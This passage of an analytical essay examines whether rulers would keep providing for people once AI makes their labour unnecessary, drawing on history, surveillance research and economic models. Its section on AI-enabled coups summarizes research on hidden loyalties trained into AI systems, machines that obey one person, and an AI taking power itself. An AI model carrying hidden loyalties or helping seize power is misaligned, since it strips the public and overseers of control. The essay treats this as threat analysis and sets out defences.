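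Civil wars happen when much else is changing, so the comparison alone can't show that fear was the cause. Paglayan looked closely at Chile, where miners and radical politicians in the north rebelled in 1859. The government won, then took control of primary schooling and expanded it most in the provinces that had rebelled. Politicians who had thought mass schooling was a waste of money began to argue that it would prevent another war.

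The United States does not fit this account. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men could already vote by the 1830s, when the country's movement for public schools began. The country never adopted a national curriculum, and its Civil War did not lead to the kind of state-run schooling that wars prompted elsewhere. Paglayan's theory fits elected governments less well than governments that feared their people.

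Schools of this kind show that rulers can provide for their subjects more to control them than to benefit them. A child may still benefit from learning to read in a school meant to teach him to accept his place. But a ruler with this motive has no reason to provide more than obedience requires, and would switch to a cheaper method if it worked as well. He could give every child an AI tutor that taught loyalty, or he could stop teaching and watch people more closely. Rulers might keep educating people for obedience after they stop educating them for work, because a ruler who no longer needs workers can still fear revolt.

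### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

For about a century, rulers also needed huge numbers of men to fight. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways greatly increased the size of armies in the nineteenth century by letting states move and supply far more soldiers. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could precisely hit distant targets made mass armies less desirable.

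States that conscripted millions of people also taxed the rich much more. The top rate of income tax in the United States went from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage, in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass mobilization led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy to share the burden fairly. In their view, if young men without property had to risk their lives, rich men who stayed at home should at least pay. British politicians began to talk of a "conscription of income", according to a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, *Taxing the Rich*, on FEE, the website of a free-market foundation.

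Voting rights do not explain these taxes nearly as well. The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*, another review of the book, reports that Scheve and Stasavage could not attribute the shift towards progressive taxes to universal male suffrage. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She finds that wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served substantially raised the top tax rate, and argues that democracy did not.

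Governments at war also need money urgently and may tax the rich because the rich have it. That would explain high wartime tax rates without any argument about fairness. It explains less well why the size of the army matters, but large armies are also expensive, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The fairness argument works only while ordinary people do the fighting. Scheve and Stasavage predict that taxes on the rich will rise again only if supporters of those taxes find a compensatory argument that suits peacetime. A government that fought with drones and missiles would not owe the public compensation for military service. People might ask for compensation for lost jobs instead, but a government may find it easier to refuse them because it doesn't need unemployed workers to win a war.

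### Cheaper to watch than to feed

Automation would give people more reason to revolt. Suppose AI raises total income from 100 to 1,000, but the public still gets 40 and the controller gets 960. Even a revolt that destroyed 90 percent of output would leave 100 to share, more than twice the public's 40. The controller could also afford to give the public more. An extra 20 a year would be worth spending if it cut the yearly chance of losing everything by just over 2 percentage points.

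But he would compare that spending with other ways to be safe. If surveillance costing 5 reduced the danger as much as welfare costing 20, he would buy the surveillance. He might also make a revolt pointless by building machines that obeyed only him and stopped working if someone else seized them. In the model, this would bring μ close to 1, so θ > μ would no longer hold even though he had nearly all the income.

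The best evidence on this choice comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest led local authorities to buy facial-recognition systems and whether the systems then reduced unrest. They found 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news events, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. They also used data on nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

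Places with more unrest later bought more facial recognition, through bodies such as city police departments, and these purchases were followed by less unrest. The suppliers benefited too, and the researchers describe a cycle in which spending on political control funds new AI, which then strengthens that control. Democracy Digest quotes Beraja as saying the results suggest that "the technology is effective in chilling unrest."

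Cameras probably deter protest by worsening Olson's collective action problem. A protester in a large crowd used to be fairly safe because the police could arrest only a few people and did not know who the rest were. If software can identify most of the faces, each person has to expect a visit from the police later, so fewer people turn up, and the police may not need to hurt anyone.

Some of the fall in recorded unrest could be a fall in reporting, because Chinese authorities censor the news. Police forces that buy cameras may also hire officers and arrest organizers, and the effects of those measures are easy to mistake for the effects of the cameras. The contracts also predate today's AI systems, which can read messages as well as recognize faces, so the study could underestimate what a government could do now, but nobody can estimate by how much from these data.

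Surveillance in China seems to have made protest more dangerous but not impossible. In November 2022, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the government's strict pandemic controls. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, partly because of the protests and partly because of the spread of the virus and the cost of the lockdowns. The police later traced some of the protesters.

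### Soldiers who can't refuse

A ruler whose surveillance fails to prevent a revolt needs people who will obey an order to shoot. In February 1917 much of the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds it had been sent to control, and the tsar abdicated within days. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, but the Chinese government imprisoned him and found other commanders who would. The need for soldiers' consent is therefore an unreliable check on rulers, and it works best when many soldiers refuse at once.

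Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. AI systems that could replace both groups might let a small group, or one person, seize power, even in an established democracy.

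The authors expect the danger to come mainly from the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and they describe three risk factors:

- An institution's leaders could have an AI workforce that was loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone could train hidden loyalties into AI systems, which the organizations using them might not detect.
- A few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

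Davidson described several ways this could happen in an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin 2025). Conspirators could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own automated force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the limits on his office. Hadshar has since said that slower changes, such as growing inequality and AI making it harder for people to understand what is happening, could be just as dangerous.

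In the earlier condition, an army of obedient machines would push f, the chance that repression fails, towards zero. The elite would then have no reason to concede anything, however angry the public was. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same point in their worry about officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

The argument is about systems that nobody has yet used in this way, and it is stronger on motive than on timing. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones and still had to recruit hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Russia raised its signing payments until, in some regions, a recruit got more for enlisting than he could have earned in a year. The state provides for these recruits because it needs soldiers, but it pays them individually and doesn't have to be fair to everyone else.

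Someone planning a coup would also have to trust the AI. A reader of a LessWrong summary of *AI-enabled coups* objected that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a disloyal system to take over, because he could no longer easily use people to control it. This gives a cautious ruler a good reason to keep some human soldiers, but it may not deter a reckless one. It also would not protect the public if the AI took power, since the AI would have no use for human soldiers either.

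Davidson and colleagues recommend spreading control of AI. They say governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, auditors should check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and companies should share their most capable systems with others. If three companies supplied an army's AI, a plotter would have to corrupt all three, much as he now has to win over several generals.

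### What people could still do

AI could also help a ruler's opponents. Rebels in Myanmar used cheap commercial drones against a much better-armed military and took a good deal of territory in 2023. The military then bought more drones and jamming equipment, and the rebels' advantage shrank. A tool that anyone can buy helps the weaker side most while it is new. Software that translates, plans and organizes could help a scattered opposition act together, but a government that controls the networks and the most capable models can use the same software to find the opposition's members.

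Foreign rivals could give a controller another reason to look after people. A hostile state can recruit spies and saboteurs from a resentful population, and a ruler may prefer people who would defend the country even if he doesn't need them as soldiers. But rivalry also pushes him to spend on weapons and data centres, and he may think internal security is a cheaper defence against spies than general prosperity. The case for provision is strongest where an enemy is close and the machines are easy to damage.

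Workers have more leverage during the transition than they would have afterwards. A few thousand people run the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AI depends on, and for now no machine can replace all of them. Like the Iranian oil workers of 1978, they could cause great damage by stopping work. Sabotage needs even fewer people, but it makes repression easier to justify, and the public may side with the government.

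The problem of promises is most severe for that leverage. Suppose people could threaten a successful revolt this year but never again, because automated police would be in place by next year. Then q is zero in the earlier example, and the elite's best credible offer is a single payment of 30. That offer is worth 430 in total to the poor, compared with 600 for a revolt. Fear of being punished by a later revolt would not make the elite keep paying, since they expect none.

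Acemoglu and Robinson's solution is to give people the vote, but their model assumes that nobody can take it back. They defend this assumption by saying that a coup is difficult once people have the vote and political parties have formed. A coup that needed no soldiers would be much easier. A concession made during the transition would therefore last only if it also gave people some control over the machines that could be used to take it back by force, such as the power to inspect them or switch them off.

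## Goodwill, belief and custom

A controller with obedient machines might gain neither income nor safety from looking after people, but he could still do it because he cared about them, or because his faith or his country's customs required it. Governments already spend heavily on people who will never work again. In 2023 the average OECD country spent 9.4 percent of its national income, about a fifth of all government spending, on old people and survivors such as widows, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. Olson's autocrat would have got almost none of that money back.

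### Why governments pay pensions

An obvious explanation is that pensioners vote. If that were the main reason, dictators would pay them less. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2003), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, checked this with data from 1960 to 1990. They scored each government from 0 for complete autocracy to 1 for complete democracy and estimated an equation of this form:

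pension spending = b × democracy + c × (percentage of people over 65) + other terms

Spending is a percentage of national income, and the other terms control for factors such as income per head, population and communist rule. In the 110 countries with enough data, b was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.44. Thirty years of full democracy instead of full autocracy made almost no difference to pensions, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gap of much more than 1 percent of national income. Age made a large difference. With c at 0.58, a country where 20 percent of people were over 65 spent about 5.8 percentage points more than one where 10 percent were. Education and other welfare spending did not differ reliably between democracies and autocracies either.

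These dictators were more likely than elected governments to execute and torture people, and their military spending was higher by about 3.4 percent of national income. Mulligan and colleagues conclude that dictators differ from elected governments mainly in what they do to keep rivals out of office.

A companion paper, *Social Security and Democracy*, follows Spain, Portugal, Greece and Chile as they gained or lost democracy. Pension policy mostly stayed the same. Greek pension spending grew more slowly under the colonels, and Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile raised employers' payroll tax by almost 40 percentage points between 1973 and 1975.

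Votes could still be the reason in democracies if dictators have a different reason to pay about as much, and they may. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2018), in *The Autocratic Welfare State*, studied 140 countries from the 1880s onwards. Autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, but covered fewer of their people, and autocracies with pensions were less likely to break down. They argue that autocrats direct pensions to the groups whose support they need. A promise of money in thirty years also gives an army officer a reason to want the regime to last that long. A ruler who provides pensions for his own safety has no reason to extend them to people who can't threaten him.

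Pensions are also deferred pay. A forty-year-old worker accepts payroll taxes partly because she expects to collect a pension one day. If the government stopped paying today's pensioners, she would doubt its promise to her, and might work less or hide her earnings. She may also have parents to support, and their pensions leave her with more money and time. A ruler who needs her work therefore gains something by supporting retired people. This explanation fits the finding that age matters and the form of government doesn't. But it wouldn't apply to a generation that never had jobs, because they would have earned no deferred pay and nobody would need their children to work.

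Pensions are under pressure even though voters and workers support them. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) projects that the number of people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64 will rise from 33 in 2025 to 52 in 2050. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* projects that spending will rise only from 8.8 to 10.0 percent of national income over roughly the same period. If both projections are right, public pension spending per person over 65 will fall relative to national income per person of working age.

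Foreign aid comes closer to pure goodwill, because people in poor countries can't vote in rich ones and mostly don't work for them. Rich countries gave about half of 1 percent of their national income in aid in the early 1960s and about a third of 1 percent in 2024, and several large donors, including the United States, have made deep cuts since. Some of this money was meant to win allies, so the share given out of goodwill is lower. But most people feel more for their compatriots than for strangers abroad, so a controller might be more generous to his own country.

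### Whether it matters who rules

Goodwill can protect people only if rulers have some freedom to act on it. Olson's theory suggests that they have little, since two selfish rulers in the same position would make the same choices. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005) tests whether the person in charge makes a difference by looking at 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths don't usually happen because the economy is doing badly, so their timing is close to random. If leaders didn't matter, the change in a country's growth from the five years before a death to the five years after should have been no larger than its usual variation.

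It differed by more, and they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The figure for the 29 autocrats was 2.1 points, which after ten years would leave a country about 23 percent richer than it would be under an average leader. They found no detectable effect for the 22 democrats. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties, though there were only nine of them. Neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth would change after his death, which makes it less likely that the leaders differed only in their time horizons.

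Other economists have questioned the contrast between autocrats and democrats. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, report that William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that leaders explain at least as much of the variation in growth in democracies as in autocracies. For their own test, Berry and Fowler repeatedly shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and checked whether growth matched the real terms of office better than the shuffled ones. It did, and more so in autocracies. The same test found little evidence that chief executives affected their companies' performance. If a company controlled AI, its chief executive's character might therefore matter less than a dictator's, but the test measured effects on performance, and nobody has run it on generosity.

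The same limit applies to the dictators. A leader who raises growth may be competent rather than kind, and Jones and Olken found no strong evidence that a change of leader altered government spending. Jones's later survey, *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (2008), left open whether good leaders help their economies or bad ones merely get in the way. The statistics show that an unconstrained ruler has room to do as he likes, but we have to look at particular rulers to learn what they like.

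### What rulers believed

Louis IX of France (reigned 1226–1270) believed that God required him to care for the poor. His friend and admirer Jean de Joinville, writing decades later, reported that Louis had 120 poor people fed in his household every day. Around 1260 Louis also founded the Quinze-Vingts, a Paris hospice for 300 blind people that survives as an eye hospital. The hospice is stronger evidence of sincere charity, because blind beggars paid no taxes and were not going to overthrow him. But piety also added to a king's prestige, so some of his charity may have served his own interests.

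Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost far more. After Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807, the navy spent some sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape put the cost at nearly 2 percent of national income a year, including what the country lost in sugar and trade. Enslaved Africans had no leverage over the British government, but religious campaigners at home did, because governments needed their votes in Parliament. The case is evidence that goodwill can move a government when people with influence feel it, but not that a ruler without voters would have done the same.

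Belief has also led secure rulers to do great harm, as it did with Stalin and Mao. Louis IX had cartloads of copies of the Talmud burned in Paris, and his first crusade cost several years of royal revenue. Between 1609 and 1614 Philip III of Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity. They made up more than a quarter of Valencia's population, and many landlords there objected because they lived on Morisco rents. The crown said it feared the Moriscos would help the Ottomans, and it may have believed this, but an Olsonian king would be reluctant to expel so many taxpayers.

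Jones and Olken mention two more recent examples. Ayatollah Khomeini cast Iran's war with Iraq in strictly religious terms, which is said to have prevented peace negotiations for years. In Mozambique, Samora Machel set up a one-party communist state and nationalized all private land. Income fell an average of 7.7 percent a year during his eleven years in power and rose 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. He was also fighting a rebellion that Rhodesia and then South Africa supported, so his beliefs do not explain all the damage.

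Nazi Germany is the worst case for people who cannot work. Officials described disabled people in institutions as a burden on the healthy, and set schoolchildren arithmetic problems about the cost of caring for disabled patients. In 1940 and 1941 doctors gassed about 70,000 of these patients. Families found out, and in August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, preached against the killings. Hitler ordered the gassing to stop that month, but doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Even this government took some account of relatives' feelings, but only while it needed their support for a war.

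### What a comfortable life for everyone would cost

People who are hopeful about AI often answer that a controller would need only a little goodwill, because if AI makes the world enormously rich, looking after everybody will cost very little. Scott Alexander makes a half-joking version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, addressed to well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about falling into a "permanent underclass". He thinks it unlikely that a few oligarchs will capture everything. If they do, he points out, one of them may be Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged to give 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate. In that case, Alexander says, the worst that could happen to his readers is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

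The arithmetic behind the joke is sound. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year for about 8.3 billion people, or about $14,500 each. If a controller gave everyone $10,000 a year, a modest income in a rich country and a good one in most others, it would cost $83 trillion. The table shows what share of output this would be if output grew and prices stayed the same. The last column assumes growth of 30 percent a year, far faster than any large economy has sustained.

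| World output compared with today | Cost of $10,000 for everyone | Years to get there at 3 percent growth | Years at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 69 percent of output | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 6.9 percent | 78 | 9 |
| 100 times | 0.7 percent | 156 | 18 |
| 1,000 times | 0.07 percent | 234 | 26 |

If controllers were as generous to everyone as rich countries now are to poor ones, output would have to be about 200 times what it is today before people could live on what they were given. That would take about 20 years at 30 percent annual growth. People who lost their wages before then would need something else to live on.

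The number of controllers also matters. Suppose ten controllers each had a tenth of an economy a thousand times larger than today's. If nine gave nothing and the other gave 1 percent of his income, he would give $120 trillion a year, more than enough for everybody.

All this assumes that a controller's generosity grows with his wealth. Let M be his income and H what he spends on people. If he cares about them with a small weight w, and each further dollar means less to him the more he already has, he might maximize

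log(M − H) + w log(H)

His best choice is H = wM/(1 + w). With w at 0.01 he gives away about 1 percent of his income, so people get a hundred times as much when he is a hundred times as rich. But suppose that his own wants never run out, because he is collecting galaxies and the thousandth pleases him as much as the first. He then maximizes

(M − H) + k log(H)

and his best choice is H = k, however rich he becomes. People get the same amount in an economy a thousand times larger. Foreign aid has behaved somewhere between these two cases. Rich countries have become several times richer since 1960 and give more dollars than they did, but a smaller share of their income.

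If w is zero, it makes no difference how little providing for people would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used this point in a 2024 essay against the hope that a superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone because the planet gets less than a billionth of the sun's light. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, would be about $77, and he will not send you $77 just because you ask. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, thinks it quite possible that an AI would care about people slightly, in which case it would matter a great deal that they need so little. They disagree about whether w would be exactly zero, and nobody has found a way to measure w for a system that doesn't yet exist. This is less of a worry with human controllers, since few people are wholly indifferent to everyone else. But some rulers have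 wanted certain groups to suffer, and w would be negative for those groups.

### Land, rivals and successors

The table is also based on constant prices, but machines could outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues warned. Suppose half of the $10,000 goes on things made mostly from land and energy, and their price rises as fast as output. When output is 100 times larger, that half will still cost about 35 percent of output, which brings the whole package to about 35 percent instead of 0.7 percent.

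That is close to the worst case, because people could get by on less of what had become expensive. Farms and pasture cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, mostly because people eat meat, so a controller could feed everyone from a much smaller area. Sunlight brings the Earth thousands of times as much energy as people use, and a controller who could build in space might give up little by leaving the Earth to people. But he would probably use the closest land and power stations first, so people would face shortages before any of this abundance arrived.

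Rivalry between controllers is another objection. A controller who feeds people has less to spend on machines, so a rival who feeds nobody may overtake him. The size of the rival's advantage depends on how much the first controller spends. For example, two controllers might start at equal size and each grow by 30 percent a year if they reinvested all their income, with growth falling in proportion to the share they spend on people. If the first spends 0.7 percent of his income on people every year and the second spends nothing, the second will be about 3 percent larger after twenty years. If the first spends 6.9 percent, the second will be 38 percent larger. If he spends 69 percent, the cost of the package at today's output, the second will be 32 times as large.

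A 3 percent handicap would decide only a very close contest, but a controller who had to spend two-thirds of his income on people would lose any contest. Rivalry, like the shortage of land, would therefore do most harm while the world was still fairly poor. The two controllers could agree to provide for people, as countries have agreed on minimum standards for workers, but each would have to be able to check that the other was complying. A controller with no rivals would not have this problem, but he would also have nobody to restrain him.

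Goodwill also has to last through changes of ruler. If each new controller has a 95 percent chance of caring about people, and one who doesn't care ends the payments permanently, the chance that people are still provided for after 20 successions is only 36 percent. Even at 99 percent, it is 82 percent. Jones and Olken found that growth changes unusually when an autocrat dies, which suggests that successors differ, at least in how well they run an economy. A new ruler can also be better than the last. According to Jones, countries have become democratic at about three times the usual rate after an autocrat was assassinated. But this offers little hope if the controller's power rests on machines that his successor inherits.

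An AI system that controlled itself would not die, so it might never have a successor. But it might retrain itself or build newer systems, and each new version could have slightly different aims.

Values may also change because people are no longer needed. The historian Ian Morris argues that societies tend to adopt the values that suit their way of getting energy. Farming societies mostly accepted kings and slavery, and industrial ones came to prefer equality and democracy. If he is right, a society in which machines did the work might gradually come to see unemployed people as a nuisance, even if its founders had meant well. His account covers very long periods and has many exceptions. For example, people in rich countries now show concern for disabled people and animals, which does not obviously make those countries more productive.

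### Property and old promises

People who expect nothing from goodwill sometimes trust custom instead. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that it matters more for powerful AIs to share our laws than to share our values. He compares people living among such AIs to today's pensioners. Younger workers could easily overpower pensioners and take their savings, but they don't, and Hanson doesn't think kindness is the only reason. The young rely on the same banks, courts and contracts for their own savings, and seizing one group's property would weaken everyone else's protection. AIs that traded with one another would need property rights too, so they might respect ours to avoid making their own less secure.

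The argument is strongest if there are many controllers, if people own a small part of the total, and if nobody can rob them without alarming the rest. History gives most reason to doubt the third condition. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over the Cherokee nation's land. Georgia still gave the land to white settlers by lottery, and in 1838 soldiers marched the Cherokee west. Perhaps a quarter of them died on the journey. The settlers' own property remained as safe as before. The robbery did not frighten people who were safe, because everybody could see who might be robbed and who might not. The distinction between people and AIs, or between the owners of AI and everybody else, would be just as easy to see.

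A less violent example is the samurai, Japan's warrior class, who had been paid hereditary stipends. After 1868 a new government wanted a modern army, and in 1873 it began conscripting commoners. The samurai now had no military function, and their stipends took up about a third of the government's revenue. In 1876 the government forced them to exchange the stipends for bonds. Many lower-ranking samurai could not live on the interest, and inflation soon reduced its value. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them. Custom got the samurai a settlement worth several years' income when they might have received nothing, but it did not preserve their living once the army could do without them.

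English monks did somewhat better when Henry VIII took the property of more than 800 religious houses between 1536 and 1540. He gave a life pension to most of the monks and nuns whose houses surrendered. He wanted quick surrenders, so he had a reason to make them attractive, and he hanged several abbots who resisted. Still, later governments kept paying for decades, though the pensioners could do nothing for them. The pensions cost less each year as the monks and nuns died, which must have made the promise easier to keep, but a promise to support the whole population for ever would have no end date.

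A government can also formally keep a promise without providing what the promise was meant to guarantee. In the 1990s Russia kept paying its pensioners, but prices rose so fast that the pensions bought much less, and in some years the money came months late. A controller could do the same by fixing a payment in money and letting the price of land and energy rise.

Customs like these last partly because thousands of judges, clerks and bank employees follow them out of habit, and a ruler who wants to break one has to get all of them to stop. If AI systems did those jobs, the survival of the customs would depend on the systems' instructions. Systems that upheld existing law whoever gave the orders could keep paying a pension for longer than any civil service has, but if one person could rewrite the instructions, that person could cancel every pension in the country at once.

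## Votes and ownership as claims on machine income

Custom protects a pension only as long as nobody with the power to cancel it wants to. A vote or a share in a company is a firmer claim, because voters can replace a government and shareholders can sue. Neither depends on whether the holder works. A retired bus driver's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and a share pays the same dividend whether or not its owner has ever had a job.

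### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts from the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in office. The coalition may be a few dozen officers in a military regime and roughly half the voters in a democracy.

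Suppose a leader has 1 million a year to spend on keeping his supporters. He can divide the money among them or spend it on clinics worth 50 a year to every resident. If he needs 100 supporters, cash gives each of them 10,000, so he pays cash and everyone else gets nothing. If he needs 100,000, cash gives each of them only 10, so he runs the clinics. Clinics become the better choice when he needs more than 20,000 supporters, because each one's share of the cash is then less than 50. The clinics serve everybody, including people who opposed him.

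A small coalition is also cheaper to keep loyal. When a leader's circle has few places and thousands of men could fill them, a general who deserts will probably have no place in the next leader's circle. So he stays for a modest share of the money, and the leader keeps the rest. A voter in a democracy has about an even chance of being on the winning side next time, so his loyalty costs more.

This does not depend on what the supporters produce, because the leader provides benefits in exchange for support, and an unemployed voter can give as much support as anyone else. If the theory is right, automation would not remove an elected government's reason to run clinics, though it might remove an autocrat's.

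The evidence is less clear than the theory. The four political scientists found that countries with larger coalitions provided more public goods, but coalition size is hard to separate from other features of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the method used to separate them was faulty and that most of the results disappeared when they corrected it. Morrow and his co-authors replied with a new test that still favoured coalition size. If Clarke and Stone are right, voters may have clinics partly because of a free press or independent courts, and elections alone would protect them less.

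Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in 2009 that governments living on oil or foreign aid tended to respond to threats of revolution by cutting public goods such as press freedom and the right to assemble. Governments that needed their citizens' labour were more likely to expand public goods and to democratize. Eibl and Hertog found that threatened oil rulers became more generous. Both findings can be true, because a ruler can open clinics, which mostly don't help an opposition to organize, while closing newspapers, which do.

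The theory also assumes that a country's rules determine the size of the coalition. An elected president needs millions of voters only because judges, officials and soldiers would stop obeying him if he lost an election and stayed in office. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed him personally, he would need far fewer supporters, even if the country kept holding elections.

### Voters who no longer earn

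McGuire and Olson gave a different reason why a democracy treats people well, and theirs does depend on income. A ruling majority that earns a share F of the country's market income restrains its taxes because they shrink its own earnings. In the earlier worked example, a majority with an F of one-third or more taxes only enough to pay for public goods. Below one-third, its preferred tax rate is

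t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

Automation that moved income from wages to the owners of machines would lower F for a majority that lives on wages. The table shows the results if nothing else in the example changes.

| Majority's share of market income (F) | Tax rate | Public goods | Total income | Majority receives, with transfers | Everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 14.1 | 56.25 | 14.1 | 28.1 |
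| 1/5 | 37.5% | 9.8 | 39.1 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| 1/10 | 44% | 7.7 | 30.9 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 6.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

A majority that votes but owns and earns nothing taxes exactly as Olson's autocrat does. Its members are still much better off than they would be under an autocrat, who would keep the 6.25 for himself. But the income they get through the vote is small, because they have no earnings of their own to give them a reason to keep the tax rate lower.

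A majority without wages can still have a large F if it owns machines. Suppose automation has eliminated all wages and the majority owns a third of the machines. It then taxes at 25 percent, transfers nothing to itself and receives 14.1 in after-tax profits, more than twice what it could vote itself if it owned nothing. The other owners keep 28.1, compared with 12.5 if they owned all the machines, so they would gain by giving a third of them to the majority.

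The owners would do better still if the majority had no vote. If they held all the machines and ruled alone, they would tax themselves 25 percent, spend the revenue on public goods for the machines and keep 42.2. People without machines would get no income. So in this example, sharing ownership is the owners' best choice only if they can't take the vote away.

The sizes depend on the formula, which assumes that taxes shrink machine income as much as they shrank income from work. Machines don't work less when their income is taxed, but their owners may build fewer of them or put them in another country.

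### Machines that can move abroad

A farmer can't move his field across a border to avoid tax, but the owner of an AI system can often choose where it runs and, even more easily, which country's subsidiary collects the profit. In the worked example, income at tax rate t is proportional to 1 − t. If owners left more readily, so that income was proportional to (1 − t)⁴, a majority without property would collect the most at a tax rate of 20 percent instead of 50. Drago and Laine worry about this, and argue that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind other countries.

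*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which AI moves income from workers to owners of capital and software who can be based abroad. In its simulations, foreigners come to own about 70 percent of the capital stock, or almost all of it if the profits from automation grow as automation spreads. These are model results, not forecasts, but they describe a difficulty for countries that import their AI. Voters there could have a majority in parliament and still have an F close to zero if the owners live, spend and pay most of their taxes elsewhere.

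Governments have some ways to resist. Olson observed that capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies, even though the democracies already have plenty of it and offer only modest returns. Suppose a machine earns 10 percent a year at home. Abroad it would earn 9 percent after tax, but a 3 percent chance each year that the government there will seize it lowers the expected return to about 6 percent. The home government could tax nearly 40 percent of the profit before the owner would gain by moving the machine.

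Countries can also act together. In 2021, more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies. But in January 2026 they exempted groups based in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, from its main rules. Data centres are harder to move than profits because they need land and power. A share in a company pays its owner wherever the company operates, which is one reason some governments with oil money have bought shares around the world.

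### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska comes closest to paying its people as owners. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties would go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not the money paid in. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend. A state law set the amount by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years.

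The dividend was popular. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it should spend some of the earnings on government, and 83 percent said no. The price of oil collapsed in 2014, and the state, which has no income tax or general sales tax, ran a deficit of about $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

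A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the constitution protected the money paid into the fund but not the dividend. The legislature had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, and the governor could veto it, regardless of the formula. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full amount, but the legislature has mostly paid less. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 instead of the roughly $3,800 the formula would have given.

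The fund has survived, and in 2025 it held more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident. The state now withdraws about 5 percent of it a year and spends most of that on government, so Alaskans still benefit through schools, roads and not paying income tax. But when the government needed money, it cut the dividend that the law had promised to everyone equally. The cut hurt poor families most, because $1,000 matters much more to them than avoiding a tax they would hardly have paid.

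Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad. Each year Parliament spends about 3 percent of the fund's value, its expected return after inflation, on the ordinary budget rather than on cheques to citizens. Drago and Laine put the fund at over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per person, so 3 percent is about $9,000 each. The rule is an agreement among the political parties that an ordinary majority could abandon, and the government went above 3 percent during the pandemic. It has still lasted more than twenty years, among voters who pay high taxes and watch how the government spends them.

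Norway collected so much because it taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and also owns large stakes in the fields. The companies stayed because they couldn't move the oil, and the profit left after tax was still worth having. A country that taxed AI profits at 78 percent would have no similar way to keep the companies, unless it controlled something they couldn't get elsewhere.

### Taxes and shares for an AI economy

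Korinek and Lockwood prefer to begin with a tax on consumption, because it taxes spending whatever the source of the money, without discouraging saving. They prove that a consumption tax at a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. A tax that adds 25 percent to prices, for example, has the same effect as taking 20 percent of everyone's wages and savings. Once wages have gone, the consumption tax is equivalent to the one-off wealth tax alone.

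Suppose an economy has two people, an owner with 100 a year to spend and a jobless neighbour with nothing. The government taxes consumption and divides the revenue equally between them. If the tax doubles prices, the owner consumes 75 and the neighbour 25. If it multiplies prices by ten, they consume 55 and 45. The owner still earns the full return on his savings, so he has the same reason as before to build machines. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that high consumption taxes would in practice drive people to evade them and trade on the black market.

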